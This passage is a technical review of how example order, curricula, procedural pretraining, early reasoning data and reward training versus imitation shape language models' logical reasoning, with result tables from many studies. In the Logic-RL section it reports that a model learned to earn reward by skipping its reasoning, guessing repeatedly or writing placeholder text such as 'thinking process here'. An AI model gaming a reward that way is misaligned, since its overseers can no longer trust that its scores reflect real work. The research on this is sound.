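Steps are less free than premises. Suppose Alice is kind, tired and brave, and a proof that she is trusted has five steps.

| Step | Rule | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If brave, then calm | – |
| 2 | If kind and tired, then quiet | – |
| 3 | If quiet, then careful | Step 2 |
| 4 | If careful, then patient | Step 3 |
| 5 | If patient and calm, then trusted | Steps 1 and 4 |

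Step 5 has to come last, and steps 2, 3 and 4 have to stay in that order. Step 1 can go anywhere before step 5, which gives four valid orders: 1-2-3-4-5, 2-1-3-4-5, 2-3-1-4-5 and 2-3-4-1-5. These are 3.3% of the 120 possible orders. If the training data always uses the same valid order, a model can't learn from it which parts of the order matter.

*Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) therefore added reordered copies to the training data. It shuffled the premises of each problem for one set of models, and for another it rearranged the steps of the solution without moving any step ahead of one it depends on. It fine-tuned three models on about 1,000 problems from each of three logic collections, FOLIO, RuleTaker and LogicNLI. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers on test problems with shuffled premises.

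| Model | Answers only | Answers only, shuffled premises added | Written steps | Written steps, reordered steps added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 61.8 | 69.0 | 64.7 | 67.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | 52.9 | 62.6 | 61.6 | 63.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 44.5 | 58.4 | 62.9 | 67.4 |

Adding copies of the training problems with shuffled premises improved all three models, perhaps because the copies made the 1,000 problems harder to memorize. The models probably didn't improve by becoming less dependent on premise order. Before He and colleagues added the copies, the models scored at most two points lower on shuffled test problems than on the originals, and the copies raised both scores by similar amounts. Shuffling still helped when the models trained for equal numbers of steps, but this doesn't rule out memorization, because a model trained only on the originals sees each of them more often in those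 steps. Mistral-7B's gain is also hard to interpret, because fine-tuning on the original problems had left it no better than before.

He and colleagues then rearranged the steps without regard to their dependencies, which lowered 15 of 18 scores. The largest drop, 7.6 points, was on FOLIO, where half of the proofs allow fewer than a tenth of the possible step orders. Shuffling both the premises and the steps also lowered 15 of 18 scores. On RuleTaker, accuracy rose from 77.3% with one shuffled copy per problem to 83.5% with three, then fell to 77.7% with five.

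Individual differences of this size may be due to chance. When the premises were shuffled to different degrees, Llama-3-8B scored 80.6% at a τ of about −0.6, 64.3% at −0.2 and 74.8% at 0. Nothing about the logic would explain such jumps, so results probably vary by several points between training runs. The harm from ignoring dependencies is more credible because it appeared for nearly every model and collection.

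Another weakness is that GPT-4o-mini wrote the proofs after seeing the correct answers, and the example that He and colleagues use to explain their method is invalid. It concludes that Jumbo is not sleepy from the premises that a sleepy Jumbo must be a baby elephant or a mammal, and that a living Jumbo cannot be both an elephant and a mammal. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a sleepy mouse called Jumbo would satisfy every premise. The proof has the same pattern of dependencies as the one about Alice, and it is invalid in all four orders.

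### Easy problems first

A curriculum is a planned order of training examples, usually from easy to hard. It seems well suited to deduction, where long proofs consist of the same steps as short ones. Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* on models with 0.6 to 9 billion weights. One kind of problem describes a chain of people, each of whom has more or less of something than the previous person or exchanges something with them. The difficulty is the number of steps in the chain. The models trained on chains of one to five steps and were tested on chains of up to 18. The other problems were adding up longer lists of quantities and solving puzzles about knights and knaves.

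The researchers compared a random mixture of difficulty levels with four schedules. Two went through the levels one at a time, from easy to hard or from hard to easy. The other two started with the easiest or the hardest level and gradually added the rest. Every schedule had the same number of training updates. None was consistently better than the random mixture, whether the models imitated worked solutions or learned from rewards. Imitation sometimes left a model worse at the harder problems than before training.

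Mordig and colleagues suggest that this result arises because the order of examples should matter less to a model that learns surface patterns than to one that learns rules. But a model that learned the rule equally well from any order would produce the same result. All four models for which the paper lists scores at each level solved at least 95% of the one-step chain problems before training, so they could learn little from an easy phase. The result therefore applies to models that already know the basic steps. The researchers add that a curriculum might still speed up learning, or work better if it adapts to the model's progress.

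*Ladders of Thought* (2026) reports such a benefit. Its adaptive curriculum produced the fastest learning and the highest final accuracy. An easy-to-hard order also beat a random one, and a hard-to-easy order was worst. Results under reward training also disagree. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) found that neither easy-to-hard nor hard-to-easy training matched a uniform mixture overall.

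In *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on 20,000 mathematics problems and changed only the order of the problems, which they sorted by several measures of difficulty. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when they sorted by number of reasoning steps.

| Model | GSM8K, shuffled | GSM8K, easy first | GSM8K, hard first | MATH, shuffled | MATH, easy first | MATH, hard first |
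|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 53.5 | 54.3 | 56.1 | 21.7 | 25.8 | 19.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4 | 59.8 | 65.6 | 18.8 | 16.4 | 17.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.5 | 60.4 | 70.9 | 18.6 | 21.9 | 20.3 |

Starting with the hard problems worked best on the easier test, GSM8K, but no order was best in every case. Jia and colleagues conclude that the best order depends on the model, the task and the measure of difficulty, and that order alone can substantially change what a model learns.

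Much of the variation could be chance. Each test had 512 problems, so for two models that are both right about 60% of the time, the standard error of the difference is roughly

√(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 512) ≈ 3.1 percentage points.

Only Llama's gain of 8.4 points on GSM8K clearly exceeds what this would produce, and it is one of more than a hundred comparisons. The shuffled baseline may also have scored low by chance in some comparisons. On ASDiv, an easier test, Gemma beat it with all eight difficulty-based orders, which were four orders and their reverses.

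In pre-training, the evidence for a curriculum is a little better. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) took the data from three curricula up to the point where each model had performed best, shuffled it and trained again. The results were worse than with the ordered data. This separates the effect of order from the effect of which texts were used, but choosing the ordered model's best point as the cutoff favours the ordered version. The measures of difficulty, such as token count and compressibility, also have little to do with logic.

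### When the order itself carries information

LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, found a far larger effect of order in a two-layer transformer that learned modular addition, in which totals wrap around at 9,973. Every run used the same initial weights and the same 300,000 training sums, 0.3% of those possible.

| Order of the training sums | Accuracy on new sums |
|---|---|
| Sorted by the remainder when the first number is divided by 99 | 99.5% after 487 passes |
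| One random order, repeated in every pass | 99.5% after 659 passes |
| A new random order in every pass | 0.30% after 5,000 passes |
| Sorted by the answer | 0.01% after 5,000 passes |

To see how order can matter, consider two successive batches of examples, A and B. Training on A changes the weights from θ to θ′, so B then produces a different adjustment from the one it would have produced first. The gradient, which determines that adjustment, is approximately

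∇*L*_B(θ′) ≈ ∇*L*_B(θ) − η*H*_B(θ)∇*L*_A(θ).

Here *L* is the error on a batch, η is the step size and *H*_B describes how the error on B curves as the weights change. The last term depends on which batch came before. These terms can add up if the order stays the same in every pass, but if it changes each time, they point in different directions and largely cancel out.

The network learned something from the order of the examples. When LeDoux sorted the sums by remainder, the network learned to represent numbers as waves with a main frequency of 101, which is 9,973 divided by 99, rounded. This frequency appeared in all six runs, each with a different random seed, even though no single sum contains it.

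It is doubtful how far this result applies to deduction. LeDoux points out that almost any fixed order of such numbers contains some periodic structure, which modular addition happens to need. The evidence that the network fails to learn with new random orders comes from a single run. A fixed order also puts the same sums in the same batch every time, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of batch composition from that of sequence. When a smaller version of the task used 26.5% of the possible sums, the network also learned with new random orders, and learned only about 20% faster with fixed ones. Large models are trained on most of their pre-training text only once or a few times, so they have little opportunity to learn from a repeated sequence.

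### Formal data before ordinary text

Developers can also train a model on one type of data after another. Cheng and colleagues' network, which they trained on logic first, later did better on elementary language tasks. Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, started with even simpler data, the output of short algorithms that balance brackets, sort symbols or remove duplicates. They then trained the networks, which had up to 1.3 billion weights, on ordinary text, computer code or mathematics problems written in words.

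Adding 0.1% to 0.3% extra data at the start was enough to improve on ordinary pre-training. The networks also reached the same prediction error with 55% of the original amount of ordinary text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics.

Experiments with two-layer networks help to explain the benefit. In one task, the network saw 30 pairs of symbols and had to give the partner of one of them. Training first on balanced brackets raised accuracy from 10% to 98%. Other skills benefited from initial training on other algorithms. The benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the symbols within each sequence, so it depended on the sequences' structure. Keeping only the attention layers from the first stage and resetting the rest sometimes worked better, which suggests that the network had learned useful ways of looking things up along with patterns that did not transfer.

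Looking up a symbol is part of applying a rule, since a model has to find the facts that match each condition. But none of these tasks is deduction. The comparison also can't show whether the formal data has to come first, because the baseline networks never saw any. Lacombe and colleagues mixed formal problems into ordinary text and also found an improvement. To measure how much the timing matters, an experiment would have to compare models trained on the same formal data before the ordinary text, mixed into it, and after it.

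### Reasoning data early or late

Companies often wait until fine-tuning to train models on worked solutions. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) tested whether that is too late. They pre-trained models with eight billion weights on a trillion tokens each. One model's data contained only general text, code and mathematics from the web, while 20% of the others' data was questions with reasoned answers. They then fine-tuned all the models on reasoning data and finally trained them with reinforcement learning.

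Right after pre-training, the model trained on the largest and most varied collection of reasoning data led the baseline by 28.4% in mathematics and 9% in programming. Fine-tuning did not close the gap, even when the baseline received more fine-tuning data. By the end of training, early reasoning data gave an average lead of 19% on the hardest benchmarks.

Variety in the data mattered most in pre-training, where it brought a gain of 11%, while quality mattered most in fine-tuning, where it brought a gain of 15%. Adding more fine-tuning data of mixed quality did not improve the average score and lowered mathematics scores by 5%. Adding a small set of carefully chosen solutions to varied pre-training data made little difference before fine-tuning, but produced a further gain of 4% after it.

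The models with early reasoning data also had much more of it. Their early data included 200 billion tokens of reasoning data, 20% of a trillion, while the standard fine-tuning set had 4.8 million examples of at most about 32,000 tokens each, or less than 160 billion tokens in one pass. So the advantage may come partly from the amount of reasoning data, not only its timing. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science and programming, and higher scores could reflect more knowledge or more practice with similar questions as well as better inference.

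### How large the models were

Premise order affects large commercial models, but the proposed remedies and training schedules come from much smaller ones.

| Recommendation | Largest model trained |
|---|---|
| Add reasoning data during pre-training | 8 billion weights, trained from scratch on a trillion tokens |
| Add copies with shuffled premises or validly reordered steps | 13 billion weights, fine-tuned |
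| Don't expect sorting by difficulty to improve fine-tuning | 9 billion weights, fine-tuned |
| Start with data from simple algorithms | 1.3 billion weights |
| State facts in both directions | A 12-layer network similar to GPT-2 |
| Repeat the examples in a fixed order | A two-layer network |

The recommendation to add reasoning data early has the most realistic test, because Akter and colleagues put their models through every training stage a company would use. The advice about premises and sorting comes from fully pre-trained models, but only from brief fine-tuning on narrow sets of problems. Stating facts in both directions has a clear rationale and takes little effort, although a large web corpus probably already states many common facts both ways. The only support so far for a fixed order of examples comes from modular addition.

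## Training by reward instead of imitation

When a model imitates worked proofs, training pushes it towards every word of one solution. In the kind of reinforcement learning that developers use for logic and mathematics, the model writes its own solutions and a program checks only the answers, so the wording doesn't matter. A method that works on more problems earns more reward, and a valid rule of inference works on every problem. This is the main reason to expect reward to favour rules.

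In GRPO, a widely used version of this training, the model makes several attempts at each problem. An attempt with reward *r* gets the score

*A* = (*r* − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If two of eight attempts are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct attempts then score about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training makes every token of the correct attempts more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely.

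Rewarding a correct answer reinforces all the tokens in the response, including those that did nothing to produce the answer. If the correct answer is that Alice is trusted, a model that concludes this because the problem has four rules gets the same reward as one that proves it. Reward therefore reinforces shortcuts too, unless the training data includes enough problems where the shortcuts fail. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) makes this argument about written reasoning in general, based on experiments with 40 kinds of task.

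Wang and colleagues got a more encouraging result on problems in which each wrong option has a proof that fails at a single premise. They rewarded a model only for its answers, then had a theorem prover check about 89,000 statements in 1,768 of its correct solutions. The premises supported 94.6% of the statements. In 89.4% of the solutions, the earlier statements were enough to establish the final answer.

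### Changing the rules after training

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison of training by imitating worked examples (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) and training by reward (reinforcement learning, or RL). In one task, the model has to combine the values of four playing cards to make 24, using each card once. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test, the prompt gave their values as 11, 12 and 13. In the other task, the model follows instructions to navigate city streets. It trained with compass directions such as "north" and was tested with "left" and "right".

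The researchers trained a Llama model with 11 billion weights on each task, using either text or images. The table shows the percentages of card games solved and navigation steps done correctly under the new rules.

| Task | Before | After reward training | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
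| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

Imitation made the model's score much worse. If the model had only failed to learn the new rule, its score would have stayed about the same, so it had probably learned a habit, such as answering "north" whatever the prompt asked for. Training by reward produced real but modest gains. In the card game, the model still failed about 85% of the time, so its successes are only weak evidence that it had learned a general rule. It also needed some imitation training first, because otherwise its output had no stable format to score.

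*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that the imitation examples contained no long reasoning traces. The amount of data may also matter. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), Hou, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on 12 other kinds of task. Reward training raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Imitating one correct solution per problem worked less well, but reward training had used eight attempts per problem. When the researchers matched the number of correct solutions, about 39,000, imitation did almost as well as reward training. When they also added about 98,000 incorrect attempts to match the total number of attempts, it did equally well.

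Larger sets of solutions covered more of the rarer methods, and Hou and colleagues think this is why they helped. Training on the best set even beat reward training, but 90% of that set came from the reward-trained model. So imitation could pass on methods found through reward training, but this doesn't show that it could have found them on its own. Format may also explain some of the gap in the smaller comparison. One model trained by imitation scored 1.1% on a test whose questions mostly have ten options, far below chance.

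*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) likewise reports that ordinary imitation can match or exceed reward training if the data are suitable. With unsuitable data, the gap between the two methods can be extreme. Wang and colleagues trained one model by reward and another on verified proofs of the same logic problems, using equal numbers of training sequences. The table shows the two models' scores in per cent.

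| Training | New logic problems | Average of eight outside benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 | 49.4 |
| Imitation of proofs | 97.3 | 24.1 |
| Reward for correct answers | 90.3 | 55.7 |
| Reward for format only | 37.4 | 49.4 |
| Random reward | 32.2 | 48.1 |

The model trained by imitation was better at the logic problems but lost half of its score on other tests. However, the proofs it copied were terse and uniform, and its solutions contained about 7 statements each, compared with about 50 for the model trained by reward. Its learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was also ten times higher. The experiment shows that imitating narrow, unfamiliar text can do great damage, but it is weaker evidence about imitation in general.

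### A few thousand puzzles

In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B by reward on fewer than 5,000 knights-and-knaves puzzles, each with three to seven people. Other researchers had shown that models memorize such puzzles during fine-tuning.

The model soon learned to earn reward by skipping the reasoning, guessing repeatedly, or filling the reasoning space with phrases like "thinking process here". The researchers tightened the rules until a proper format earned 1 point and a correct answer earned 2, with penalties for failing at either. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved.

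| People in the puzzle | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49 | 40 | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| After training | 99 | 99 | 92 | 80 | 67 |

The eight-person puzzles were larger than any in training. The model's scores also rose, in relative terms, by 125% on AIME problems and by 38% on problems from the AMC, an easier competition. Hou and colleagues measured a closely related model at 4.7% on one year's AIME, and a 125% gain on that score would be about six percentage points.

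Xie and colleagues infer that the model developed abstract ways of solving problems. It may also just have learned to write more, since its answers grew from about 500 tokens to 2,000. In a separate comparison, however, they found that longer answers were not necessarily better. They did not run a control with uninformative rewards. In the table from Wang and colleagues, random and format-only rewards brought no improvement outside the training task, which makes it more plausible that rewarding correct answers mattered here too.

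When Xie and colleagues altered the training puzzles, the model trained by reward held up much better than one trained to imitate. But the imitating model had learned only from the shortest correct answers, and results from Hou and colleagues suggest that such a small, uniform set of examples puts imitation at a disadvantage.

### How training effort grows with proof depth

Wang and colleagues measured how many training steps Qwen3-4B needed to reach 90% accuracy on problems up to a given proof depth. With only "if ... then" rules, it needed 12 steps for depth 16, 27 for depth 32, 53 for depth 64 and 80 for depth 96.

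If effort grew exponentially, each additional 16 levels would multiply it by the same factor. The first two figures would make that factor 2.25, and depth 96 would take nearly 700 steps. The real figures fit a power law instead:

*T* = *a* × *D*^γ.

*T* is the number of training steps, *D* is the depth, and *a* and γ are constants fitted to the data. Doubling the depth multiplies the number of training steps by 2^γ at any starting depth. The power law fitted better than an exponential curve for all five kinds of logic, and the exponential curve overshot at large depths. Deep proofs therefore take many training steps to learn, but they don't quickly become unreachable.

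The exponent depends on how expressive the logic is. Each row of the table adds an operator to the row above. The last column shows the percentage-point gain on the eight outside benchmarks after training up to depth 12 (depth 16 for the first row).

| Logic | γ | Effort when depth doubles | Gain elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| "If ... then" only | 1.05 | × 2.1 | 0.5 |
| With "and" | 1.67 | × 3.2 | 2.0 |
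| With "not" | 1.77 | × 3.4 | 2.3 |
| With "or" | 2.11 | × 4.3 | 4.9 |
| With "for all" | 2.60 | × 6.1 | 8.1 |

Models trained on richer logic also trained for longer, but the gains ranked in the same order when each model had trained for about 100 steps. To check that the operators' meaning mattered and not just their wording, the researchers added logically redundant phrases such as "and True" and "or False" to "if ... then" rules. These additions hardly changed the exponent.

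Counting training steps understates the computation needed, because the model's answers grow longer as it learns. When computation is measured in arithmetic operations, the exponent for the richest logic is 3.12. That logic was tested only up to depth 14, which is too short a range to predict what would happen at depth 100.

The trained models also had a limit, with those trained to depth 12 and 14 falling to the level of guessing at about three times that depth. A model that is right 90% of the time at depth 14 should still be right about 73% of the time at depth 42, if the number of inferences grows in proportion to depth and the model stays equally reliable at each one. These models must therefore have become less reliable at each inference as the problems got longer.

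### Easy problems first, with rewards

Wang and colleagues compared three ways of choosing training problems for the logic with "and". A curriculum that moved to deeper problems whenever the model reached 70% accuracy gave an exponent of 1.33, compared with 1.70 for an even mixture of depths and 2.36 for only the deepest problems. With the richest logic, the curriculum lowered the exponent from 2.60 to 2.30.

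Mordig and colleagues, by contrast, had found no schedule that consistently beat a random mixture, even with rewards. The results are compatible because Mordig and colleagues compared accuracy after equal amounts of training, while Wang and colleagues measured how quickly a model reached a fixed accuracy, with a curriculum that adapted to its progress. Logic-RL found that a curriculum gave a slight advantage, and only midway through training, although its introduction claims that a good curriculum always wins.

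### New reasoning or more reliable reasoning?

Reward can only reinforce what a model already writes at least occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, therefore asked whether models trained by reward can solve anything that their base models, the same models before that training, cannot. They gave both up to hundreds of attempts per problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* succeeds is

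1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A base model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

With one attempt per problem, the models trained by reward did better than their base models. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights led by about nine points at 128 attempts. A base model could also solve nearly all the competition problems that its reward-trained version could. In contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger model's traces could solve a wider range of problems than before. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reward training makes a model more likely to use reasoning it already has, but adds no new reasoning and narrows the range of reasoning it can produce.

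Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' results, so the researchers read each model's solutions to the hardest school problems it had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Their evidence that the base model could have written the trained model's solutions is more limited, since it comes from two problems.

The test's result for the same improvement also depends on the length of the problem. Suppose that training raises the chance that each inference is correct from 80% to 99%. On a proof of 20 inferences, the base model succeeds about 1% of the time, so 256 attempts will usually include a success and the test will show no new ability. On a proof of 60, the base model succeeds in about one attempt in 650,000, while the trained model succeeds more than half the time. The test would count this as a new ability,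 although training has only made each inference more reliable.

### Combining skills the model already has

Several replies to Yue and colleagues look for new ability in how models combine skills. Yuan, Chen and colleagues report in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that models trained by reward learned to apply known string operations one after another, and they regard this as a new skill. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked problems and tested them on chains of three. A model with four billion weights solved 69% of the chains, compared with 40% after reward training on single problems.

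*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used puzzles in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The training data excluded every puzzle with a solution of the form *A*/*B* + *C*, or a longer version of it, but the model trained by reward learned to use these forms anyway. The base model could write them, but rarely for the right puzzle, even with 512 times as much sampling. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, where the researchers knew all the pre-training data, a small network also learned to solve new problems through training by reward. Before that training, it had rarely solved them, even with many more attempts.

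Other experiments found no new methods after training by reward. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught small models to solve arithmetic problems by working forwards, backwards, or either way at random, then trained them by reward on longer problems. Models that knew one method levelled off at 50% to 60% accuracy. The model that knew both reached at least 95%, mainly because it learned which method suited which problem. *OMEGA* (2025) found strong gains on separate mathematical skills, but accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026), the base model could not do the task, and reward added no combinations beyond those the imitation data had taught.

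The results mostly fit the view in *Primitives and Paths* (2026) that the outcome depends on which component skills a model starts with. The GRPO formula explains part of this. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, every score is zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) addressed this by having a teacher write solutions to 20 problems at the edge of the model's ability before each of three rounds of reward training. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5. Presumably the model learned new methods from the teacher's solutions, and reward training made it use them more reliably.

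Evidence from inside the models is also mixed. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that reward training changes what a model outputs but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 features related to reasoning that were inactive early in reward training and active by the end. It interprets them as new abilities, though activity alone doesn't show what a feature contributes to an answer.

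### A method learned and then abandoned

In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) gave a model the code of a function on strings of digits, together with an output, and asked for two inputs that would each produce it. For example, the function might double each digit and keep the last digit of the result, so that 1 and 6 both become 2. The model can work backwards through the function one digit at a time, or try whole strings until one fits.

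After reward training, the model solved about 90% of these problems, including ones with functions it had never seen, and worked backwards in 85% of its solutions. But when the outputs were longer or the new functions changed the length of the string, it worked backwards less than half the time, and most of its failures were endless lists of guesses. Accuracy fell to 6% on functions that changed the length. The model had already used a general method successfully, so neither a missing skill nor a shortcut in training explains the failure.

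Pang and Wang then replaced half of the training problems with ones whose function allows only one correct input. The new problems were no harder overall and looked less like the test. Yet the model worked backwards almost twice as often on the difficult problems and solved many more of them, probably because guessing seldom earns a reward on the new training problems.
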